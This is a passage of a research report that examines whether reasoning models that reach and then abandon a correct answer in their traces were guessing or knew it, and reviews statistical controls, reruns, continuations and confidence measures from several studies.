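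They divide overthinking into two kinds. In verbose overthinking, the model reaches the correct answer, keeps reasoning and still ends with it. In harmful overthinking, at least one forced answer is correct but the final answer is wrong. Harmful overthinking is what we have called an abandoned correct answer, as detected by forcing. They compare each model's normal accuracy with that of an oracle that stops the trace at the first correct forced answer.

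| Model and benchmark | Average steps | Correct without reasoning | Correct at the end | Harmful overthinking | Correct with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 125.5 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 372.5 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 177.1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 514.2 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

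The oracle raises Qwen3's score on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%, and the model's first correct forced answer comes after about 30 steps on average. Across five other models and six benchmarks of image questions, the oracle adds an average of nearly 10 percentage points. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that an inability to stop at the right time holds current models back, as do limits on their reasoning.

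The oracle's gain adds no new evidence of harmful overthinking, because the oracle rescues exactly those traces that contain a correct forced answer and end wrong. This is why the last column of the table is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding. The oracle also gets many tries, since a typical AIME trace contains more than 370 forced answers and only one of them has to match. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, limit k to 32 in their tests because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck. Forced answers from neighbouring steps are far from independent, so 372 of them amount to many fewer than 372 independent attempts, but nobody has measured how many.

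Qwen3's final answer was wrong on 44.2% of the GPQA questions, and half of those traces (22.1% of all questions) contained a correct forced answer. With four options, uniform guessing would produce the same result if the failing traces visited an average of 1.5 of the three options they did not end on. For InternS1, the figure is 1.7. That is not many over more than a hundred forced answers, although some traces never change their forced answer. Caldarella and colleagues do not report how many options each trace visited, so we can't tell whether guessing would account for the whole GPQA result.

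Uniform guessing does not explain the correct answers on AIME 2025. Qwen3's final answer was wrong on 41.7% of problems, but about 80% of those traces contained a correct forced answer. A trace guessing uniformly among 1,000 numbers would have to try about 800 different ones to include the correct answer that often. That is more than twice as many as it has steps, so the model clearly had information about these problems.

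The model's ordinary ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 15 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79% chance of including at least one success. So the harmful rate on AIME would not be surprising if a trace's roughly 370 forced answers were equivalent to about 15 independent attempts. The 10% success rate is an assumption, and a forced answer early in the trace may do worse than a full attempt. The percentages are also based on few cases, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

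A rule that stops without knowing the gold answer is a fairer test of whether models should have stopped. Caldarella and colleagues tried one on the image questions, stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% when the rule waited for five steps and to 63.2% when it waited for two. The harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1%, respectively. The rule recovered none of the oracle's gain, as we would expect if many correct forced answers looked no different from the wrong ones at the time. A better rule might do more, particularly one that used the model's confidence.

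Caldarella and colleagues also tested whether their method was producing the effect. They varied the random seed, the wording of the added line and the model that extracted the answers, and found that the first correct forced answer came at similar points each time. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the wording, but chance hits remain possible because a problem with few plausible answers will produce early hits on every run.

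Finally, they had a judge model compare the last correct point of each failing image trace with its end and identify the mistake in between. Across 4,842 traces, the judge mostly found misread images and faulty logic, and comparatively few calculation errors. In one example, a model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though it had explained that herring would increase. That error is real and easy to check, but they gave the judge the correct answer and asked it to explain a change for the worse in every case. They didn't ask it to explain changes from wrong to right, which were common. On AIME, Qwen3 was right on 25.0% of problems before it started reasoning and on 58.3% at the end, so reasoning moved many more traces from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

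### Does the answer format rule out chance?

Caldarella and colleagues argue that their correct forced answers were not random fluctuations, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice ones (0.11). Random fluctuation, they say, should have produced at least as much of it on multiple choice, where a model can easily pick the right option by chance.

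They are right that accidental hits are more common on multiple-choice questions. But their two figures count only solved questions, those the model got right at some point in the trace, so the figures measure how often a model loses a correct answer once it has hit one. Random fluctuation predicts more such losses on free-form questions.

A model that drew every forced answer at random would show the same pattern that Caldarella and colleagues take as evidence against guessing. The image traces in the stopping experiment averaged 17 steps, which gives 18 forced answers including the one before the first step. With four options, 99% of random traces would hit the gold answer at least once and 25% would end on it, so about 75% of the traces that hit it would end on a different answer. With 1,000 possible answers, only 1.8% would hit it and 0.1% would end on it, so that share rises to 94%.

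The size of the two figures is better evidence for their view. The models lost 11% and 24% of the correct answers they reached, far less than the 75% and 94% expected from guessing alone, so they were not guessing on most questions. But a mixture of knowledge and guessing would also fit. If a model knew and kept the answer to 85% of the multiple-choice questions it solved at some point, and guessed on the other 15%, it would lose three quarters of its correct guesses, or 11% of the total. Every correct answer it abandoned would then be a chance hit.

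The two formats also use different questions. If the free-form questions were harder or led to longer traces, that alone could explain why models abandoned more correct answers on them. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would remove this problem.

### Giving wrong answers the same treatment

A more direct control is to count how often models reach and then abandon a particular wrong answer. If they do this with the correct answer in 10% of failing traces, and with an equally plausible wrong answer in 10% too, there is no reason to think the model knew the correct one.

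In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the intermediate values in a correct solution appeared in models' responses to engineering problems. For four of the eleven models tested, responses with wrong final answers still contained 46–59% of these values. The researchers estimated that no more than 17.5% would match by coincidence, so the models had done a good part of the correct work. A search for abandoned answers also needs to allow for accidental matches. Searching each failing trace for another problem's gold answer would measure the rate of such matches without assuming how a model guesses.

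The choice of wrong answer for comparison matters because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a small model that reasons in its internal activations without writing anything. They read off its preferred option at each of 30 steps on 260 four-option questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option for at least three steps and then switched to another. The option it abandoned was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, the next closest 22% and the least similar 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but one third is the fairer comparison because these figures divide the cases among three wrong options.

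Almost any correct answer would look special next to an unlikely wrong option, so the tempting wrong option is a tougher and fairer comparison. When this model switched answers, it chose the correct one in 52% of cases, compared with a third for a random choice among the three remaining options. This may not hold for models that reason in writing.

Another control is to compare changes from correct to wrong with changes from wrong to correct. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, studied four models that describe an image several times within one trace. Between one look and the next, the description went from correct to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to correct in 4.0%. A researcher who collected only the correct-to-wrong changes would have plenty of examples of models abandoning a correct description, but would miss that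 the models corrected themselves about as often.

The changes could be far from random even though the two figures are nearly equal. Suppose 80% of the descriptions were correct to begin with. Then the models would have changed 4.2/80, or about 5%, of their correct descriptions and 4.0/20, or 20%, of their wrong ones, making them about four times as likely to abandon a wrong description as a correct one. If the changes were random, the two rates would be about the same. The control therefore has to include how many descriptions started out correct and how many started out wrong, as well as how many of each were changed.

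Ma and colleagues also examined traces that contained two conflicting descriptions of an image, such as which way a sign points. The final answer usually agreed with the later description, and more often when that description was correct. It agreed 81.4% of the time when the later description was correct and the earlier one wrong, and 68.9% of the time when the order was reversed. Answers to mathematics problems may behave differently.

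### Problems the model almost never solves

When a model's ordinary ability could explain a hit, researchers can use problems that the model can't ordinarily solve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used such problems in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* to study whether models admit to using a clue that gives away the answer. Earlier experiments had assumed that a model used the clue if it got a question wrong without it and right with it.

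METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 GPQA questions without giving it a clue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those (31%) right the second time. Blind guessing would get 25% right, and a model that could rule out two wrong options would get 50% by guessing between the other two. The model may also have solved some of the 16 on its second try rather than guessing.

METR therefore collected 199 hard problems with whole-number answers, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A hit on such a problem would be much more impressive than one on GPQA, but ten failures don't prove that the model can't solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

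At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with ten failures is about 26%. At this rate, p, ten failures in a row have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 and p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10). Five independent attempts would then include a success 78% of the time. The filter rules out blind guessing as an explanation, but not a modest ability to solve the problem.

After n failed attempts, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* to decide when a model cannot solve a problem. With 128 attempts and no success, they put the upper limit at 3/128, or 2.3%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row on every problem.

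### Requiring a minimum success rate

The opposite approach is to look at problems that the model usually solves. Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the model's attempts are correct. They illustrate it with two imaginary models, one that has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt and one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model's pass@k rises to 99.9% while the second's stays at 50%. At τ = 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ is zero and the second's is still 50%.

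They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1 the weights are equal. For k = 32, 97% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.1, so pass@32 mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem occasionally. In their tests on five kinds of mathematics problem, a model without reinforcement learning on those tasks solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After training with the most successful method, it solved 33.6% and 23.3% respectively.

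A threshold on how often a model succeeds in fresh attempts would pick out the abandoned correct answers that are least likely to be luck. If a model solves an AIME problem in most fresh attempts but abandons the correct answer in one trace, that answer is unlikely to be a chance hit. The threshold has to suit the question format, though. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses one success in eight to exclude "lucky guesses", which works for its open-ended algebra problems. It would not work for four-option questions, where blind guessing is right about one time in four.

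A success rate below the threshold doesn't prove luck either. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, which is barely distinguishable from the 0.1% that uniform guessing would score on an AIME problem. Yet when the model does succeed, it may have gotten all five steps right. Researchers can't distinguish that case from a lucky guess by counting successes, so they also have to check whether the working is valid.

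## Does the correct answer come back when the model is run again?

Suppose a trace on the codes problem reached 120 but ended on 144. A researcher can rerun the problem from the start, or continue the trace from just after 120, and count how often each method ends on 120. Reruns measure how well the model can do the problem, while continuations measure how likely it is to keep an answer it has reached at that point in the trace.

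| Reruns that end on 120 | Continuations that end on 120 | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | A slip. The model can solve the problem and held the answer, and the original ending was unlucky. |
| Most | Few | Something in this trace leads the model away from an answer it can usually reach. |
| Few | Most | The trace had made progress that the model rarely makes, or the model sticks with whatever it has written. |
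| Few | Few | A chance hit, or an answer that the model regularly overrides. |

If both counts are low, the researcher has to read the reruns as well as count their final answers. If the model repeatedly reaches 120 and then switches to 144, it regularly overrides 120. If 120 appears no more often than 96 or 168, it was probably a chance hit.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, found examples of both slips and scatter. They cut traces from AIME problems wherever a word such as "wait" marked a change of direction, and had the model continue from each cut to a new final answer. On some problems the model had originally got wrong, most continuations reached the correct answer. On others, they reached many different wrong answers, and the correct one only occasionally or never. Choosing the most frequent answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13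 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025, or about four and three problems out of 30. This choice doesn't use the gold answer, so hindsight can't explain the gain. But a continuation from an early cut is almost a rerun, so the gain may partly reflect the models' general ability on these problems rather than information they retained late in the trace.

Small samples and tight token limits can both distort these counts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a model with a true success rate of 50% will get at least three of four continuations right 31% of the time. Bulut therefore ran four more continuations at 148 points where the first four had given mixed results. The new four were also mixed at 58% of these points, so success rates at many of them are in fact middling.

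The token limit matters because a model may fail a rerun only because it runs out of tokens. On one set of problems, the small model Ministral-3 3B could solve 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. For a fair comparison, Bulut gave reruns as many tokens as the old trace and its continuation used together. Continuing the old trace did better than rerunning in all nine exact comparisons. But with a larger allowance, reruns reached a 75% success rate in 11 of 13 cases. The old traces mostly saved the model work and seldom contained anything it could not find again.

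### How often does a model lose a correct answer by continuing?

Zhou and colleagues measured this directly by comparing two chances at each point in a trace. The "commitment" is the chance that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped there, and the "verdict" is the chance that its final answer will be correct if it keeps reasoning. If the commitment is higher, the model should stop.

We cannot tell from the verdict alone whether further reasoning will do harm. A verdict of 50% fits a model that has already reached 120 but will abandon it in half of its continuations, so continuing hurts. It also fits a model that has only a wrong answer so far but will reach 120 in half of its continuations, so continuing helps.

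Watching the verdict over time doesn't help either, because an accurate forecast already allows for everything that might happen later, including the loss of a correct answer. Its next value may be higher or lower, but on average it equals the present one, which makes the sequence a martingale. Researchers often train probes to predict whether a trace will end correctly, but a steady prediction from such a probe is not evidence that the model won't soon abandon a correct answer.

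To measure the gap between the two chances, Zhou and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They selected every trace with a correct forced answer in its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and took the earliest checkpoint where the forced answer was correct. This gave them 379 checkpoints. From each one they ran four continuations, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole trace. Since the forced answer was correct at all 379 checkpoints, any fall in accuracy came from continuing.

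The average loss was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. At least one continuation lost it at the other 31 points, including 13 where at least two did and three where all four did. The original trace had ended wrong from 12 of the 379 points. New continuations from those 12 kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the others. The 12 points therefore produced about 25 of the roughly 55 losses. If every point had carried the same small risk, new continuations from the 12 would have kept the answer about 96% of the time, so chance alone can't explain all 12 of the original wrong endings.

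In reruns, abandoned correct answers were similarly concentrated in certain problems. Zhou and colleagues ran the model eight times on each of 367 harder problems, and 100 of the 2,936 traces abandoned a correct answer. If every problem had the same risk, the number of such traces per problem would follow a binomial distribution, like heads in eight tosses of a biased coin. The actual variance was 2.6 times larger. The 100 traces came from 57 problems, compared with about 89 expected under equal risk, and ten problems accounted for 40% of the traces. On problems where the original trace had abandoned a correct answer, 23.8% of reruns did so again, compared with 2.1% where the original had kept it.

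In 2,089 of the same reruns, the model had a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens, and 4.8% of these ended wrong. In the other 847, it had no correct forced answer that early, and 29% ended right. By this rough comparison, early correct answers lasted much more often than early wrong ones. But most of the early correct answers presumably came from easier problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the few problems where the model kept losing them.

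### Twelve traces that lost the answer

Zhou and colleagues ran two further tests on the 12 points whose original traces ended in a wrong answer. They sampled 16 forced answers at each point and, in a separate experiment, ran eight continuations from each. Together, the results divide the points into three groups.

| Points | Forced answers that were correct | Continuations that ended correct | What this suggests |
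|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94–100% | 6 to 8 out of 8 | A slip |
| 2 | 81% and 100% | 0 and 1 out of 8 | An answer that this trace regularly overrides |
| 4 | 38–62% | 0 to 2 out of 8 | A guess, or a weak preference |

In six of the 12 cases, the model held the correct answer firmly and usually kept it when run again, so these look like slips. In four others, it never held the answer firmly. Those four still count among the 379 points because the main experiment recorded only the most likely forced answer, and an answer with a 38% chance can be the most likely. In the remaining two, the model seems to have had the answer and to have been regularly led away from it.

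The grouping is rough because one success in eight continuations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 47%. The model also ran out of tokens in 85 of the 96 continuations from these points, so the researchers had to force its final answer. This happened in 28 of 96 continuations from similar points in traces that had originally ended correctly. An earlier version of the experiment allowed 4,096 more tokens after each point, and 76% of its 192 continuations still reached the limit without an answer. Many of these traces seem never to have settled on an answer, so "overridden" may be too strong a word for them.

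Raising the token limit does not eliminate the losses, however. When Zhou and colleagues let a new set of traces run to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% abandoned a correct answer, compared with 2.5% when they scored the same traces at 4,096 tokens. All of this work is on mathematics, with models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues ran the continuations only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Much larger models may lose answers less often, or for different reasons.

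### Inserting a false correction

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon its answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a line in which the model appears to notice an error and names a wrong answer as the correct one. They used a wrong answer the model had given in another run on the same problem or, if there was none, the correct number plus one. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the correct answer only 32.2% of the time and the inserted wrong answer 64.4% of the time.

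When they let the model continue instead, it nearly always recovered, ending on the correct answer in 93.6% of continuations, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. It ended on the inserted answer in only 5.0%. A vaguer line that called the current answer incorrect without proposing another had little effect on either measure.

Forced answers therefore depend heavily on the last thing in the trace. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace, in cases where the weaker model's forced answer at that point was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the stronger models answered correctly 21–34% of the time if they had to answer at once, and 43–68% if they could continue reasoning first. A correct forced answer can also depend on what the model has just written. If the model has just written "maybe 120" as a guess, it may well give 120 in 16 out of 16 forced answers,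 which would make it look as if it reliably knew the answer.

The recovery is better evidence that the model had a basis for its answer. The model could return to the correct answer after reading what looked like its own retraction, so the answer did not depend on the last line alone. It may have gone back to sound working earlier in the trace, or it may have solved the problem again. Only a return to the earlier working would show that the trace supported the answer.

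### If the model loses the answer again, was it guessing?

A 2026 blog post describes reruns of Gemma 4-12b-it, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. Its author forced the model to answer at every tenth of each trace, as Ballon and colleagues had done. On 179 of the 1,198 questions (14.9%), the model gave a correct forced answer at some point but a wrong final one. The rate was 12.2% on the 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on those from GPQA Diamond. Ballon and colleagues found much lower rates, perhaps partly because they compared only the answer before any reasoning with the final one.

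The author then reran these questions, and the model lost the correct answer again in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on questions it had originally answered correctly or got wrong throughout. In about a quarter of cases, the model had given the correct answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it. The author takes this as a sign that guessing is less likely in those cases, though a high probability doesn't by itself show that the model had good grounds for the answer.

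A repeat rate of 46.8% is close to what we would expect if the model reached both the correct answer and a wrong one in every run and was equally likely to end on either. Half of its runs would then pass through the correct answer and end on the wrong one. The same explanation fits the most affected problems in the reruns by Zhou and colleagues. Five problems lost a correct answer in at least five of eight reruns, but under these assumptions any given problem would have a 36% chance of doing so. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know how often the reruns pass through the wrong answer and end on the correct one. If the explanation is right, the two kinds of change should be about equally common.

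In the comments, a reader asked whether the 46.8% came from rerunning the whole question or from continuing at the point where the model had the correct answer. The reader suspected that whole reruns mostly reflect how hard the question is, and proposed keeping the trace up to the correct answer and running several continuations from there. If most of them ended in a wrong answer, the model's hold on the correct one was fragile at that point.

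The author confirmed that these were whole reruns and liked the proposal, but doubted that it would add much. If the question is hard and the model happens to guess correctly partway through, most continuations will move to another answer, just as they would if the model had known the answer and tended to lose it.

The reader is right that if most continuations abandon an answer, the model held it only weakly, whether it guessed the answer or worked it out. The author is right that we could not tell which from this result, but considers only one of the possible results. If most continuations had kept the correct answer, the original ending would look like a slip, which whole reruns could not have shown. The test is worth running because half of the 12 points from Zhou and colleagues turned out this way.

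To tell a guess from an answer the model had some basis for, the researcher also needs continuations from wrong answers. These are taken from other runs of the same question, at points where the model held a wrong option about as confidently as it had held the correct one. Suppose B is correct, C is wrong, and 30% of reruns end on each. The researcher then runs continuations from points where the model held B and from points where it held C.

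| Continuations from B that end on B | Continuations from C that end on C | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | Holding an option at that point meant almost nothing. |
| 80% | 80% | The model sticks with whatever it has picked. |
| 80% | 40% | The model had better support for B. |
| 10% | 80% | Something regularly pushes the model off the correct option. |

In both of the middle rows, the model keeps the correct answer, B, in 80% of continuations. We have reason to think it had grounds for B only in the row where it gives up C more readily than B, so a high rate for the correct answer isn't enough on its own. Zhou and colleagues ran continuations only from correct answers, and the blog post reports no continuations, so we still lack this comparison.

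### The highest of many noisy estimates

Some researchers estimate the model's chance of being correct at many points along a wrong trace and report the highest estimate. In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the model answer ten times at every change of direction in a trace and recorded the share of correct answers. In many wrong traces, this share was high at some point. They concluded that the model "temporarily arrives at high-quality partial reasoning steps".

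A researcher who picks the best of many points in a trace will usually overestimate the model's accuracy there, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is 20% at every point, so that it never gets closer to the answer. At a single point, it will get at least five out of ten forced answers right 3.3% of the time. Over 30 points, this will happen at least once with probability 1 − 0.967³⁰, or about 63%. In about 98% of traces, the best point will show at least four correct answers out of ten, twice the true rate. Neighbouring points share most of their text, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the ten answers at each point are new random samples.

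A 20% chance is plausible for these traces. An and colleagues studied a wrong response only if the model had failed the problem in all four of its attempts, and a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

More samples per point would shrink the bias, but it is simpler to choose the best point with one set of forced answers and estimate the chance of success there with a new set. Bulut does something similar by checking mixed results on four attempts that were not used to select them. However, new samples remove only the sampling noise. If the model wrote down a lucky guess at the chosen point, the new forced answers will repeat it. The highest estimate for a common wrong answer in the same trace would show how much of the peak comes from such passing guesses.

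A separate result from An and colleagues is less prone to the bias. They also cut traces at the first point where all ten forced answers were correct. A point where the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly would pass that test only about once in 1,000 tries. This method corrected 15.6% of the wrong responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7.8% of those from a related model. So some wrong traces contain a point from which the model would reliably give the correct answer. But the researchers used the gold answer, which the model doesn't have when deciding when to stop, both to find the cut and to pick a correct completion from the four sampled after it.

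The number of checkpoints per trace also affects how much an oracle can gain by stopping each trace at a correct forced answer. Zhou and colleagues' oracle had at most eight checkpoints per trace and gained only 1.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Caldarella and colleagues' oracle gained far more on AIME 2025 with hundreds of forced answers per trace, although the models and problems also differed.

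### Does longer reasoning scatter the answers?

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. Whenever one of three small models tried to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with "Wait" to keep it going. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

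They explain this rise and fall with a simple model in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers form a bell curve, and so does the reward, which is highest at the correct answer. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves and V the sum of their variances. The expected reward is then

e^(−d²/2V) / √(2πV).

The chance of a correct answer is largest when V, the variance of the model's answers, equals d², the squared distance between its typical answer and the correct one. If the typical answer is far from the correct one, more spread helps at first because some answers land near the correct one by luck. Once V exceeds d², more spread mostly pushes answers further away. If the typical answer is already correct, d is zero and any extra spread does harm. On this account, longer reasoning would produce more chance hits on problems the model can't solve, and more abandoned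 correct answers on problems it can.

Some evidence suggests that answers become more varied as traces get longer, but it is not conclusive. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and calculated their entropy, which is zero if the answer is always the same and grows as the answers become more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as the traces grew from about 2,700 to 16,100 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%. But an entropy of 3.0 is too high to come from different answers alone, so it probably also reflects differences in how the model worded the same answer. With 78.3% accuracy, even 1,000 equally likely wrong answers to every problem would give only 2.0 in natural units, or 2.9 in bits.

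Their claim that the early improvement is an "illusion" is harder to accept. In mathematics, how close a wrong answer is to the correct one means little. If the answer is 120, 119 is no more correct than 500. If a model starts to spread its answers over many possibilities, very few will be correct by luck. A five-point rise in accuracy therefore suggests that the extra reasoning fixed some mistakes.

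The later decline also comes from forcing models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. Zhou and colleagues let their model stop on its own, and found a different reason for falling accuracy in long traces. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished traces of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 8.3 points, even though the forced answers within those traces improved by 8.5 points. The overall figure fell because traces that were already correct tended to finish and drop out, leaving the harder problems. This can't explain the decline that Ghosal and colleagues found, because they kept every problem in the average at every length.

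In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme split the errors of what were then frontier models into a systematic part, which recurs from run to run, and a random part, which varies. The random part made up more of the errors as tasks became harder and reasoning longer, which supports the broader idea that these models' answers vary between runs. If abandoned correct answers follow the same pattern, those in long traces on hard problems are more likely to be slips or chance hits than answers that the model regularly overrides.

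## Does the model's confidence separate knowing from guessing?

In about a quarter of the cases where Gemma abandoned a correct answer, it had given that answer a probability above 0.9. High confidence alone doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because it may have been just as confident in wrong answers that it later abandoned. To check this, we have to compare its confidence in the correct and wrong answers it abandoned in the same traces.

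Suppose a model often gets the codes problem wrong, and in many traces it states both 96 and the correct answer, 120, before ending on 144. Its average confidence in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, could follow several patterns.

| Confidence at 120 | Confidence at 96 | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | The model is confident in whatever it has just worked out. |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | It had better grounds for 120. |
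| 0.4 | 0.2 | It had better grounds for 120, but weak ones. |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | It was guessing, or the measure misses the difference. |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | It had better grounds, or so it seemed, for 96. |

The top two rows have the same high figure for 120, and only the figure for 96 tells them apart.

The comparison should use 96 rather than the final answer, 144, because confidence tends to rise over a trace. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate each stated answer, the highly rated ones came later than the others, by about a quarter of the sequence of stated answers. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence separates correct traces from wrong ones best near the end, so it is less informative early on. If a model always tries 96 before 120, 120 could get higher confidence just because it comes later, so the traces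 should include both orders.

Averages can hide differences between traces, so it helps to count how often the correct answer outscores the wrong one, as Gekhman and colleagues do in their measure of knowledge. Suppose the scores for the correct answer, 120, and the wrong answer, 96, are 0.95 and 0.60 in one trace, 0.90 and 0.85 in another, and 0.70 and 0.75 in a third. The correct answer scores higher in two of the three pairs. Random scoring would do at least that well half the time, so the test needs many more pairs.

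### Three ways to measure confidence

One measure of confidence is the probability of a forced answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions and made the model choose a letter. They rescaled its scores for A, B, C and D into probabilities that add up to 1. This can overstate the model's confidence in an answer. If the model gives B a 9% chance of coming next, the other three letters 1% between them, and everything else 90%, B ends up with a probability of 0.9.

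The larger problem is that a forced answer depends on what the model has just written, as the inserted corrections showed. In an experiment from *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that answers questions about images reasoned and answered repeatedly, with all its earlier answers still in the conversation. The probability it gave its first answer showed some uncertainty. From the second round on, the probability was close to 1, although the only new information was the model's own earlier text. *TrAC* (2026) gives a made-up algebra example in which the model works out in its trace that x − 2 = 8 and so x = 10, but then answers 8. It might give 8 a high probability simply because 8 already appears in the trace.

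Another measure is the model's reported confidence. After each stated answer, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and took the average of the possible next digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, which hides the split between a high and a low digit. A scale from 1 to 100 and a choice of "low", "medium" or "high" ranked the answers in nearly the same order.

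A model's reported confidence can be well calibrated, which means that answers rated at 80% are right 80% of the time. But calibration is measured across many problems, so a model could achieve it by giving high ratings on easy problems and low ones on hard problems, without ever rating a correct answer above a wrong one in the same trace.

The remaining measure is a probe on the model's activations. It doesn't rely on what the model would say, but what it measures depends on what the researcher trains it to predict. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict the model's own final answer. On the codes trace, such a probe would be right if it predicted 144, so it can show which answer the model is going to give but not whether the model had grounds for 120. To test that, the researcher has to train the probe to predict whether an answer is correct.

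Even then, a probe's score depends on how the probe was trained. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same activations of Qwen3-8B and compared their scores on two kinds of failed trace. In one kind, a single step ruined the trace, and continuations from later points almost never succeeded. In the other, continuations could still reach the correct answer from every point tested. In comparisons between the two kinds, one probe gave the ruined trace the higher chance of being correct 76% of the time, and the other did so 40% of the time. This disagreement makes it hard to call either score "the model's confidence". The probes' training differed in several ways, so we can't say which difference caused the disagreement.

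### Low confidence and the decision to go back

Cheng and colleagues studied why a model that has just stated an answer sometimes stops and sometimes reopens the problem. They used a judge model to find about 67,000 stated answers in the traces of three 32-billion-parameter models. In a check against human labels, about 89% of the sentences it picked did state an answer.

Reported confidence was a poor guide to whether the model would stop at an answer. The rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the order matches perfectly, was 0.15 across all stated answers and 0.22 within single traces. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome that happens once per trace. In traces with a wrong final answer, the correlation fell to 0.01 overall and 0.13 within traces. Those are the traces that contain abandoned correct answers,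 so in the cases this report is about, reported confidence hardly predicts which answer the model will keep.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out a causal role for something inside the model, so they intervened on the activations. For each layer, they calculated

v = (average activation at high-confidence answers) − (average activation at low-confidence answers).

Adding v to the activations makes the model report more confidence, and subtracting v makes it report less. Both changes also affect whether the model backtracks. Adding v at a stated answer lowered the probability that the next word was one like "wait" or "but" by 22–34 percentage points, depending on the model, while subtracting v raised it by 36–42 points. Adding v for the rest of the trace made the models write about 1,300 fewer tokens after a mid-trace answer and state about four fewer answers. Position in the trace explains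 little of the effect on backtracking, because a version of v built from answers at matching positions kept 89% of that effect.

This suggests one way models come to drop answers. Something like low confidence makes the model reopen the problem, and each time it may reach a different answer. Most traces still return to the same answer, however often the model goes back. And low confidence doesn't always lead to reopening. Some traces end with the model remarking on how long it has spent and settling for an answer it rates poorly. Steering can also produce effects that don't occur naturally. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, adding v had a strong effect, but without steering, activations along v didn't correlate with stopping.

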